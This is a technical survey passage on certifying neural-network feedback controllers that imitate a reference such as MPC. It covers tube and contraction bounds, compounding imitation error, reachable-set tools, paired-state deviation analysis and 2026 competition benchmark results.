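*Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) gives a similar threshold for continuous-time systems. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that decreases along every trajectory of the reference's closed loop. At distance d from the target, the reference reduces this function at a rate of at least a constant times d², while the error of a network with maximum error ε can raise it at a rate of at most another constant times d·ε. The function therefore still decreases wherever d is large enough compared with ε, so the state ends up within a distance of the target proportional to ε, as in the tube formula. The result requires ε to be below a threshold proportional to the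 radius of the region, and the state to start in a smaller ball inside that region.

The same assume-and-check argument works without a reference. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) assume a range for the network's inputs and use a standard verifier to bound its outputs on that range. They then check that these outputs, together with the worst disturbances, can't push the inputs out of the range. For example, suppose a system starts at 0, and each step halves its state, then adds the network's action and a disturbance of magnitude at most 0.1. If the verifier shows that the action's magnitude is at most 0.2 whenever the state is within 1 of zero, then the state can never be further from zero than (0.2 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is inside the assumed range. The network doesn't have to be continuous,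 because the method uses only its output range. On a cart-pole system, Wang and colleagues certified robustness five times better than with a method based on the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Designing the reference to tolerate the error

As with the four-state reactor, we can treat the network's error as a disturbance. In the first example, the learned policy's action equals the reference's action plus an error d(k) between −0.05 and 0.05, so the state follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + d(k). If the state is within 0.1 of zero, it will be within 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1 of zero after the next step. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is therefore a *robust invariant set*, meaning that a state inside it stays inside under any permitted disturbance.

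*Tube MPC* builds such a set into the controller. It plans with a model that has no disturbance and adds a correction that pulls the real state back toward the plan. The correction keeps the real state within a robust invariant set centered on the plan, so the planner only has to keep the plan at least the set's radius away from every state limit. If the state in the example must stay within 1 of zero, the plan must stay within 0.9. The correction −0.7 × (gap) uses up to 0.07 of the action range, and the network's error uses another 0.05, so if the action can't exceed 1, the plan can use at most 0.88. A network with an ε of 0.5 would require a tube of radius 1, so the plan would have to stay at zero, and any action limit would tighten the constraints further.

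Schwan and colleagues turned this into a stability theorem for linear systems. It assumes the reference brings the state to a robust invariant set E around the target, despite input errors up to some limit. It also assumes a linear rule u = Kx that keeps the state in E under the same errors and brings it to the target when there are no errors. The deployed policy uses the network outside E and switches to Kx inside. If the network's largest error over the region is within the limit, the deployed policy is asymptotically stable there, meaning the state converges to the target. Their copy of the power-converter MPC with slack meets this condition.

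Without the switch, a small constant error can hold the state away from the target. In the example, E is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The network alone might leave the state near 0.1 indefinitely, while u = −0.7x halves the remaining distance at every step.

For nonlinear systems, *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* proves a corresponding result, of the kind already used for the four-state reactor.

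### A certified network with 177 parameters

Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, start instead from an ordinary MPC for a linear system, without designing in extra slack. They use the MPC's optimal cost as a Lyapunov function and prove that the state converges to a set around the target whose width is proportional to ε. An earlier analysis gave a width proportional to the square root of ε, so a network 100 times more accurate would have a guaranteed set only 10 times narrower.

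Their theorem also gives a size at which a sufficiently accurate network must exist. For a simple system with a position and a velocity, one such size is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters, far too many to build. Li and You instead trained a network with three hidden layers of eight neurons each (177 parameters in total) and checked its error with a mixed-integer program like those described earlier.

The action in this system must stay between −1 and 1. In 72% of the certified region, the MPC's action is at one of these limits, so even a small error in copying it could push the action out of range. Li and You therefore trained the network to copy a version of the MPC that keeps its actions at least 0.000891 inside the limits. The network differs from that version by at most 0.0000143, so it differs from the original MPC by at most 0.000905, almost all of which comes from the deliberate margin.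 This is below the 0.00779 that the theorem allows.

The theorem guarantees that, from anywhere in the region, the state converges to a set covering 1.0% of the region's area. In simulation, Li and You started 60 runs near the region's edge. All of them entered this set within nine steps and then continued to the target, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The proved rate is much slower. At that rate, the cost would take roughly 230 steps to come within 0.1 of its guaranteed final level of 0.63.

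A uniform ε is stricter than necessary far from the target, where the controller can tolerate larger errors. Suppose the action error in the first example is at most 0.05 times the state's distance from zero. After each step, the distance is then at most 0.55 times its previous value, so the state converges to zero without a switch. Li and You designed a policy that approximates this kind of bound by rescaling the network's inputs and outputs. In a test on a chain of masses with 12 states, the chain came to rest about 0.00000035 from the target under this policy, compared with about 0.0009 under a network trained for a uniform error. They did not certify the rescaled network, and its error in that test was within the intended bound at 99.4% of the sampled states.

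### Contraction metrics for nonlinear systems

Whether ρ is below 1 can depend on how we measure distance. Consider a closed loop with two states:

x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + x₂(k), x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k)

Every gap between two trajectories eventually shrinks to zero, but a gap of 1 in x₂ alone first grows to a Euclidean length of 1.12. In the worst direction, a gap grows by a factor of 1.21 in one step, so the recursion gives a useless bound when we use Euclidean distance. If we multiply gaps in x₂ by four before calculating the length, the worst-case factor falls to 0.64.

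The drawback of the new distance is that an action error that moves x₂ by ε now counts as 4ε. The tube's radius in this distance is 4ε/0.36, or about 11ε, so x₁ stays within about 11ε of the reference and x₂ within about 2.8ε. The true worst cases are 4ε for x₁ and 2ε for x₂, so the bound is loose but finite.

For a linear system, one weighting works at every state. A nonlinear system may need a weighting that varies with the state, which is called a *contraction metric*. It is a positive definite matrix M(x) that satisfies

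J(x)ᵀ M(x⁺) J(x) ≤ ρ² M(x)

Here x⁺ is the next state under the reference, and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of x⁺ with respect to x. The condition means that any very small gap between two states, measured with M, shrinks to at most ρ times its size in one step. This extends to states that are far apart because a path between them can be treated as a series of very small gaps, and the whole path shrinks when each gap does.

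The recursion then applies to the length of the shortest path, provided these paths stay inside the region where the condition holds. If M always weights squared distance by at least m₁ and at most m₂, the tube's radius in ordinary distance is

√(m₂/m₁) · L·ε/(1 − ρ)

A metric that weights directions very unequally can therefore prove contraction and still give a very wide tube. Finding a good M usually takes a numerical search, and the contraction condition must hold at every state in the region. For large systems, checking this can be as hard as verifying the network itself.

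Another option is to measure the gap between two runs by ordinary distance and let it grow temporarily. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses such a definition, called *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. If two runs start in different states and receive different inputs, the initial gap contributes at most C·ρᵗ times its size after t steps, and the effect of each input difference fades in the same way. The constant C is at least 1 and allows for any growth before the decay sets in. Treating the learned policy's error as the input difference gives a tube of radius C·ε/(1 − ρ) around the reference.

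### Permitted actions instead of a permitted error

All these tubes surround one reference trajectory, so they penalize a network for choosing a different safe action. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead compare the network with a set of permitted actions. They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies this set for each state.

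Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving statements about programs that control physical systems. A proof in this logic can show that a system stays safe for an unlimited time if its controller always picks a permitted action, and it also supplies an invariant set. The VerSAILLE method derives a formula from this proof that defines the permitted actions, then uses a network verifier to search the invariant set for a state where the network picks a forbidden one. If there is no such state, the safety proof also applies to the network. The verifier doesn't have to follow the physical system through time, because the proof already covers the effects of permitted actions.

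Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at 10 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 10 meters to match the other car's speed. Waiting another second before braking would use up 10 more meters, so an envelope can permit waiting only if the gap is more than 20 meters. Above that distance, the network can brake or wait, for example to save energy or make the ride more comfortable.

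Even this simple rule involves the square of the speed, and most network verifiers can handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool, N³V, that replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations, runs a standard verifier, and checks any counterexamples against the exact conditions. They report three case studies.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proof, or a complete list of unsafe regions, in 47 to 300 seconds |
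| Aircraft collision avoidance, with the other aircraft in level flight | Safe after 2 of 8 previous advisories, unsafe after the other 6 |
| Steering an airship in wind | Very good average performance, but provably unsafe in large parts of the input space |

The collision-avoidance networks, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, are versions of the VerticalCAS system described earlier. The two safe cases, which follow the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", each took about 20 minutes. In the "do not climb" case, the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples, so the proof also needed the exact check. Both proofs assume that the other aircraft flies level, and they leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. A partial search in which the other aircraft climbs or descends found counterexamples in both cases. The unsafe cases took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours each and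 had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Six seconds later, the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

An envelope handles the earlier obstacle example well because it can permit steering to either side while forbidding going straight ahead. However, someone has to find and prove the envelope first, and a network that satisfies it may behave quite unlike any controller the engineers have approved. A failed check also may not mean that an accident can happen, since the failure may be at a state the closed loop never reaches. An envelope seems preferable to a tube if the aim is safety and a proved envelope already exists, but it is too permissive for preserving the reference's behavior more generally.

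### Why a small average error does not give a tube

Imitation learning trains a policy on the recorded actions of an expert, here the reference policy. The usual evidence that it worked is a small average error on states the expert visited. The recursion requires stronger evidence, namely a bound on the largest error at the states the *learned* policy visits.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this gap can be very large even when everything else looks favorable. Their Theorem 1 concerns a learner that receives n demonstrations of H steps each, doesn't know the system's dynamics, and can't ask for more data. Let η = n^(−s/k), where k and s are fixed whole numbers and s is at least 2. They construct a family of smooth problems for which some learner has an expected error on the expert's states, summed over the run, of at most C₁·η. But for every learner that returns a "simple" policy, there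 is a problem in the family on which

expected execution error ≥ C₂ · min(1.05^H · η, 1/(M·Λ²))

The execution error is the extra cost of running the learned policy instead of the expert. C₁ and C₂ depend only on k and s. Λ limits how steeply the policy's average action can change with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope can change. A simple policy satisfies these limits and adds either no noise or noise that doesn't depend on the state. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps and about 131 for 100.

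Every system in the family is stable, both when left alone and under its own expert, so the growth doesn't come from an unstable system or a poor teacher. It comes from a direction that the demonstrations never explore. In a two-dimensional version of the construction, there are two possible systems, and their experts behave identically on all the states in the data. Once the learner copies the expert on those states, the unexplored direction evolves in one of these two ways:

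x(k+1) = (1.5 + a)·x(k) or x(k+1) = (−0.875 + a)·x(k)

The learner chooses a without knowing which system it has. One expert uses a = −1.5 and the other a = 0.875, and each brings its own system to zero in one step. But the two factors always differ by 2.375, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, and at least one system is unstable whatever value of a the learner chooses. A small imitation error elsewhere pushes the state slightly in this direction, and the closed loop then amplifies that deviation. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

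Checking a uniform bound would reveal this problem. The value of a that best hedges between the two systems is −0.3125, which differs from each expert's value by 1.1875. On states up to distance r in the unexplored direction, the action error can then reach 1.1875r. The expert's contraction rate in this direction is 0 and L is 1, so the tube would need a radius of 1.1875r. This is larger than r, so the tube doesn't fit in the region for any r and the proof correctly fails. The average error on the expert's states doesn't reveal the problem, because the expert never visits states in that direction.

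This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't show that most imitation problems behave this way. It also doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks, because their slopes jump. However, Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system from the construction and found that ordinary imitation's closed-loop error rose during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better than all the learned policies. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth, probably because the system is stable when left alone.

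Other assumptions change the result. If the system can be unstable without control, Theorem 4 gives growth of 2^H up to a cap, whatever kind of policy the learner returns. Theorem 5 shows that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert's data are spread out in every direction, for example because someone added noise to the expert's actions. Earlier work that Simchowitz and colleagues discuss shows that errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon for policies that choose from a finite list, such as language models choosing the next word. That result relies on the learner matching the expert's choice exactly most of the time. With continuous actions, a learned policy can be very close to the expert and still almost never match it exactly.

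Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues saw a similar failure in a larger system, with 64 states and two control inputs. They measured each network's error at 66,060 points on trajectories of the optimal controller, then ran it from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region. Some ordinary networks with very low test errors failed to stabilize the system. One followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then diverged. They then combined the network with a linear controller and corrected its output so that the target was always an equilibrium. Every network of this kind stabilized the system in the tests, including some with high test errors. Test error therefore predicted stability poorly, and the design of the policy near the target mattered more.

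The error on the reference's states can still be enough to bound the deviation if we know that the learned policy's own closed loop is stable. When deriving the recursion, we can apply the *learned* policy for one step from the *reference's* state. The action error then counts only at states the reference visits, but ρ becomes the contraction rate of the learned loop. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result for average error. If the learned loop is stable in their sense, the execution error is at most C·(2 + Λ)/(1 − ρ) times the average error on the reference's states, summed over the run, with no exponential growth in H. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics cannot ensure this stability, but an engineer with a model can check it by analyzing the network and the system together.

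## Computing the reachable sets of a neural network in a feedback loop

The tube formula describes the whole closed loop with one number, the contraction rate ρ. If ρ is 1 or more, or can't be calculated, an engineer with a model of the system can instead compute its reachable sets, the sets of states it can reach under the learned policy, one control step at a time. A modified version of this calculation can bound the gap to the reference policy.

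### The propagation loop

Consider again the system x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with a network that imitates u = −0.7x and a start anywhere between −1 and 1. A simulation follows one start at a time. A reachability tool follows the whole interval by repeating four operations:

1. Enclose the current states in a set with a convenient shape, here the interval [−1, 1].
2. Bound the network's output over that set. A verifier might show that the output is always between −0.7x − 0.05 and −0.7x + 0.05.
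3. Push states and actions through the dynamics. Adding 1.2x puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05.
4. Enclose the result, here in [−0.55, 0.55], and start again from that set.

The new interval lies inside the old one, so the same bounds on the network still apply. The next two sets are [−0.325, 0.325] and about [−0.213, 0.213], and later ones approach [−0.1, 0.1]. If there were a disturbance, the third operation would also add its range.

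A physical system also moves between control updates, so it could hit something between two safe samples. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) therefore divides each control interval into shorter steps and, for each step, computes a set containing every state the system could reach during it. A digital controller holds its action constant until the next update, so the paper's tool, DiffReach, adds the network's action to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero.

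To bound the state over a whole time step, the tool picks a candidate solution and an error range, then checks them. Suppose a state starts at 1 and obeys dx/dt = −x for 0.1 seconds. The tool might try x = 1 − t with an error of at most 0.01. Substituting this into the equation and integrating gives 1 − t again, with an error between −0.001 and 0.006. This error is inside the original range, which proves that the true solution stays within 0.01 of 1 − t throughout the step. If the new error did not fit, the tool would widen the range and try again.

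### Why the enclosures grow

If the second operation returned only a plain range for the network's output, [−0.75, 0.75], adding it to the range of 1.2x would give [−1.95, 1.95] instead of [−0.55, 0.55]. A next state of 1.95 would require x = 1 and an action of 0.75, but the network only produces an action that large near x = −1. If the tool keeps using plain ranges, the computed limit exceeds 600 after ten steps, while the true state is within about 0.1 of zero. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) identifies this problem in some earlier methods, which assumed that the network could output its extreme values at every state.

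The same loss occurs whenever a tool stores two related quantities separately. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) notes that the next state and the output depend on the same input, so the set of pairs that can occur is generally smaller than the set of all combinations. One remedy is to give the verifier the closed-loop map g(x) = f(x, π(x)) as a single function, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) does to enclose the states reachable in one step.

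Enclosures can also grow because the chosen shape doesn't fit the true set, which is called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool stores only boxes aligned with the axes. The smallest such box around the rotated square has sides √2 times longer. The next step rotates that box, and the tool encloses it in a larger one. After ten steps, the sides are 32 times longer and the area is 1,024 times larger, although the true set is still a square of the original size.

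Approximating curved functions adds further error at every step, so a controller that acts more often can be harder to verify, even though a higher frequency usually improves control performance. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that for a taxiing aircraft, raising the frequency shrank the area that earlier methods could prove safe, because covering the same period took more steps.

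These effects reinforce each other. A loose set covers a larger region, where straight-line approximations are worse and more neurons can switch between on and off, so the next set is even looser. A strongly contracting loop can offset some of this growth. Otherwise, the usual remedy is to split the starting set, propagate each part separately and take the union. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting into eight parts cut the volume of the computed sets from 91.94 to 27.56. However, halving the range of every state in a 12-state system produces 4,096 parts.

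### Set representations and their costs

*Intervals* require the least computation, with two numbers per state variable, but they cause the wrapping just described and discard every relationship between the variables. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) makes them especially fast by constructing an *embedding system* with twice as many state variables, one for each lower limit and one for each upper limit. A single simulated run of this system encloses every run of the original.

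A *zonotope* is a center plus multiples of shared symbols, the form used earlier to compare networks. It represents the rotating square exactly, since rotation only changes the multiples. But every disturbance and every ReLU that might switch adds a symbol. Over many steps, the tool has to merge symbols to keep their number manageable, and merging enlarges the set. Zonotopes are also convex and symmetric about their center, so they fit curved sets badly.

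*Polynomial zonotopes* allow products of symbols. For example, the points (e, e²) for e between −1 and 1 trace part of a parabola, while any ordinary zonotope that contains them must also contain the area inside the curve. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the resulting enclosures of a network's outputs as non-convex. Polynomial zonotopes have more terms to store than ordinary ones, and finding their extreme values to check them against an unsafe region takes more work.

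A *Taylor model* expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. The polynomial can become large. With 12 states and time as variables, a third-order polynomial has 560 coefficients for each state, while a linear one has 14. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms, and optionally the products of time with each variable, so that the coefficients fit in arrays of fixed size and a graphics processor can handle many arrays at once.

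*Linear bound propagation* encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input, as in the example with −0.7x. The best-known method, CROWN, works backward from the output layer and scales to large networks. The linear bounds preserve the link between state and action, but they fit poorly when the input region is large. Standard CROWN also takes a box as input, so a set represented as a Taylor model must first be converted to a box, which discards the relationships between states. Shen and Chou avoid this conversion by treating the linear Taylor model as an extra first layer of the network.

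*Mixed-integer encodings* represent every ReLU exactly, as in the earlier calculation of a worst-case action deviation. Nonlinear dynamics need piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. If the encoding covers all steps at once, those bounds are the only source of error, but a network with 100 neurons can require 2,000 binary variables over 20 steps. The encoding also does not work for networks with smooth activation functions.

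Another approach replaces the network with something simpler and treats the difference as a disturbance. This is also a deviation bound, but the simple substitute acts as the reference. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) uses a polynomial as the substitute, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) uses a smaller network, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a separate linear model for each cell of the state space. A linear model must be accurate wherever the state might go during the step, but finding out where it might go requires the model. They therefore simulate some runs, draw a region around them with a margin, and compute the reachable set. If that set leaves the region, they widen the region and repeat. The disadvantage of any substitute is that the error becomes a plain range, with no link to the state that caused it.

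### How the tools treat the network and the dynamics

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) divides existing tools into two families. *Propagative* tools push sets forward step by step, while *combinatorial* tools encode the network and dynamics as a mixed-integer program. All four tools in the 2026 competition reported by Sasaki and colleagues are propagative, as is NNV, which competed in earlier years. NNV uses *star sets*, which are like zonotopes whose symbols must also satisfy linear constraints.

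| Tool | Network | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bound propagation | Taylor models |
| immrax | Linear bound propagation | Intervals, or polytopes around a central trajectory |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| NNV | Star sets | Star sets for linear systems, zonotopes for nonlinear ones |

CORA uses a single representation, which keeps the states and actions linked but means the network has to be analyzed in a form designed for dynamics. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach analyze the network and the dynamics with methods suited to each, but have to convert between the two forms. Sources differ on how much CROWN-Reach loses in this conversion. Shen and Chou write that tools of this kind typically convert Taylor models to intervals before bounding the network. Sasaki and colleagues write that CROWN-Reach combines the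 Taylor models symbolically with the linear bounds. Both could be right if CROWN-Reach uses intervals only for the network's inputs and then expresses the network's outputs in terms of the state again.

The tools may also analyze slightly different systems. immrax currently assumes that the network updates its action continuously, so in the competition it ignores the hold between samples. Its result therefore doesn't strictly cover a digital controller that acts every 0.2 seconds. An engineer should check whether two tools model the same system before comparing the widths of their tubes.

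CORA and JuliaReach also look for violations. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the specification, it repeats that run with set-based analysis. Ordinary simulation contains numerical errors, so by itself it doesn't prove that the violation is real.

### Refining the network and the dynamics together

Network verifiers tighten loose bounds by branch-and-bound, splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, extends this search to the whole closed loop. It first unrolls the loop into a single graph, so a 20-step problem contains 20 copies each of the network and the dynamics. It can then propagate linear bounds through all of them.

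This also requires linear bounds on the dynamics. CLIPPER computes piecewise-linear upper and lower limits on each nonlinear function over a grid, then replaces them with a single linear bound above and another below. Suppose the function is x² on the range from −1 to 1, with grid points at −1, 0 and 1. Connecting the function's values at these points with line segments gives an upper limit of |x|. Any single straight line above both segments is at least 1 at x = 0, where x² is 0. If CLIPPER splits the range at 0, it can use the line x on the right and −x on the left, and the error is never more than 0.25.

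At each stage, CLIPPER can split a neuron into its on and off cases, or split the range of a state. It uses the gradient of the final bound to estimate how much each split would improve that bound, and picks the split with the largest estimated improvement. A single search can therefore refine the dynamics at one point and the network at another.

The state can be split at any step, which has no equivalent when verifying a network in isolation. Suppose a car's possible headings at step 15 span a range over which the dynamics curve sharply. Splitting the starting positions may leave two sets that both still span that range, whereas splitting the heading at step 15 divides it directly. The tool then has to recompute the later sets for each half, because bounds calculated for one half are valid only for trajectories that pass through it. Akinwande and colleagues compared this method with splitting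 only the starting set, using a car and a spacecraft's attitude controller and allowing each method 96 cases. Splitting at intermediate steps made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

CLIPPER normally puts a box around the states after each step, which is fast but discards relationships between steps. If the set at some step fails a check, CLIPPER goes back and expresses the state at that step as a linear function of the starting state and all the disturbances so far. It reuses the boxes from the fast pass as the ranges over which the linear bounds must hold.

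Akinwande and colleagues accept looser bounds to compute them faster. On the car, breaking the dynamics into elementary operations and bounding each one separately gave a set 3.3 times smaller than CLIPPER's flat bounds, but took seven times as long. CLIPPER also reports its sets as boxes, which causes wrapping and probably explains why CORA's sets were smaller on the car and navigation problems, where the set rotates as the heading changes. CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 competition problems in a discrete-time version, and CORA handled eight. These results are for a model that advances in fixed time steps, so they don't automatically apply to the continuous system or to the times between steps.

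### Running both policies as one system

An engineer could bound trajectory deviation by computing a tube for each policy and comparing the two. But as with subtracting two networks' output ranges, this would allow the policies to start from different states.

The alternative is to run both policies as one system with paired states. Let x be the reference's state and e the gap, so that the learned policy's state is x + e. The pair evolves as

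x⁺ = f(x, π_ref(x), w)

e⁺ = f(x + e, π_learned(x + e), w) − f(x, π_ref(x), w)

with e = 0 at the start and the same disturbance w in both lines. The reachable set of (x, e) directly gives the largest possible gap at each step. Computer scientists use a similar method, *self-composition*, to verify properties that relate two runs of a program. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies it to two runs of one network.

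In the system from the start of this section, suppose the reference is u = −0.7x, the learned policy is u = −0.72x and the start is anywhere in [−1, 1]. The gap then follows e⁺ = 0.48e − 0.02x. On the region from −1 to 1, the action deviation ε is 0.02. The three methods give these limits on the gap:

| Method | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing separate tubes | 0.98 | 0.480 | 0.236 |
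| Tube formula with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Paired states | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

The tube formula assumes an action error of 0.02 at every step. The paired calculation accounts for the error being only 0.02 times the state, which is shrinking. It can also give a finite bound over a short horizon when ρ is above 1 or unknown.

Boxes in the coordinates x and e are accurate enough to produce the last row of the table, but boxes around the two policies' states would reproduce the first row, because a box can't represent the constraint that the states are close.

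Good coordinates are not enough for real networks, because a standard tool would approximate the two networks separately and the loop would feed the resulting false difference back at every step. The lockstep methods described earlier avoid this, but they assume that both networks receive the same input. In a feedback loop, that is true only at the first step, and afterward the inputs differ by e. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* already handles one network with two different inputs, and Teuber and colleagues' tool handles two networks with the same input. Combining these and passing the output difference through the dynamics looks feasible, but it would double the number of states. For a 12-state system, a third-order Taylor model would then need 3,276 coefficients per state instead of 560.

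No published tool appears to compute this paired reachable set in closed loop. The closest work is *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, by Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024). They merge two networks into a larger one that takes two inputs and returns the distance between the inputs and the distance between the outputs. A standard verifier then checks that inputs a distance δ apart never give outputs more than λδ + ε apart, for chosen values of λ and ε. Unlike a bound of ε alone, this bound allows for the two policies soon seeing different states.

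For a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), their theorem limits the gap after k steps to

‖B‖·ε·(1 + h + … + h^(k−1)), where h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·λ

This has the same form as the tube formula, but h replaces ρ and is often much larger. In the example, A is 1.2, B is 1 and λ is 0.7, so h is 1.9, although the reference's closed loop has ρ = 0.5. Adding the norms, like using plain ranges, does not account for how the action counteracts the state's growth.

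Habeeb and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated landing of a rocket that starts at a height of 60, with λ = 1 and ε = 2. The bound is 3.2 after ten steps, and the same formula gives about 30,000 after 100. In a version with more stable dynamics, the bound never exceeds about 2. The actual gaps were always smaller than the bounds, especially in the first version. Habeeb and colleagues hope to use tighter bounds to transfer a safety proof to a retrained controller by checking that the gap is smaller than the old controller's clearance.

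*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) keeps the helpful cancellation by writing the gap z(t) in terms of the closed-loop matrix A_cl: z(t+1) = A_cl·z(t) + B·e(t), where e(t) is the action error. A Lyapunov function then bounds the gap by a fixed multiple of the largest action error. This bound applies to a linear loop with a known limit on the action error along the learned run.

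In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022) treat the gap between the learned and reference systems as a dynamical system that starts at zero. They split the difference in actions into the network's response to the gap and its imitation error at the reference's state. Their method bounds the total squared gap over a run and its peak, both relative to the size of the two systems' outputs. They applied it to a robot arm and an Apollo lander. Their reference model omits the real system's uncertainty, so the bound combines the effects of that uncertainty and the network. The bound also covers a run as a whole, so it doesn't show when and where the gap is largest, as a paired reachable set would.

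Gap bounds can also help compute ordinary reachable sets. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) encloses the states of a system whose safety filter corrects unsafe actions. It propagates boxes that contain the system's states under a network approximating the filtered controller, then enlarges them by a bound on the distance between trajectories under the two controllers.

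Engineers often check trajectory deviation by simulating both policies. On a second test system, Alsmeier and colleagues ran their MPC and its network from 100 random starts for 15 seconds, and the two sets of trajectories stayed close. As with action deviation, such tests can't prove an upper bound. For small networks, it seems worth running an existing reachability tool on the paired system in (x, e) coordinates first, and using one tube plus a contraction bound if the result is too loose.

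### Training a controller that is easier to certify

A fast verifier can compute much tighter bounds for one network than for another that behaves almost identically. A network can therefore be trained to have tight bounds, provided that the reachability calculation is differentiable, meaning that we can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the computed sets.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, run CROWN over the full horizon at every training iteration. They add up penalties for missing the goal, overlapping obstacles and the volume of the computed boxes, then adjust the policy's weights to reduce the total. In one comparison, they trained two policies for a simple vehicle, one with a volume penalty coefficient of 4 and the other with 0.05. The sampled trajectories were nearly the same, but the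 computed sets were much tighter for the policy trained with the larger coefficient. Computing equally tight sets for the other policy would have taken a verifier that uses much more computation.

Another penalty discourages changes in the computed set between consecutive steps late in the run. With this penalty, CROWN showed that every state in the step-22 box leads to a state in the step-23 box, which lies inside the step-22 box. The step-22 box is therefore an invariant set, so a calculation over 23 steps gives a guarantee with no time limit. Without the penalty, samples often suggest that an invariant set exists around the goal, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The penalties don't guarantee success, so Chaudhury and colleagues still have to check the specification.

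Shen and Chou apply a similar penalty to a network that imitates an existing controller, which is closer to the problem of following a reference. Their training loss measures errors in the actions and in the states they lead to, then adds a term for the total width of the reachable tube:

loss = tracking error + weight × log(1 + total width)

The logarithm stops very wide tubes from dominating the training. Long horizons can also make the early stages unstable, so training begins with a single step and gradually lengthens the horizon while reducing the initial uncertainty to its intended value. On quadrotor and object-pushing tasks, the tubes became much tighter with only a slight loss in performance.

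A narrow tube doesn't guarantee a small deviation, since the network could consistently follow the wrong trajectory. Penalizing the width of the gap e in the paired system would suit a deviation bound better, if a differentiable tool for that existed. Penalizing tube width can also push the network away from the reference, because training now balances imitating the reference against narrowing the tube. The engineer therefore has to recompute ε for the final network and check that it is still within the reference's tolerance.

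## How large a system the reachability tools can handle

The best public evidence on what reachability tools can prove comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition whose 2026 results Sasaki and colleagues published in July. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The systems are small. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the one with the most inputs (12) and outputs (6) is for a simulated airplane. The tools' developers tuned settings for individual benchmarks, so a new user can expect slower or weaker results.

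### What the tools proved in 2026

The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to prove a selection of the specifications. A control step is one update of the controller's action.

| Benchmark | States | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
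| Simple car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | Inconclusive | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | No proof |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Smaller starting set only |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller starting set only | Inconclusive | No result |
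| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive | No result | Smaller starting set only |

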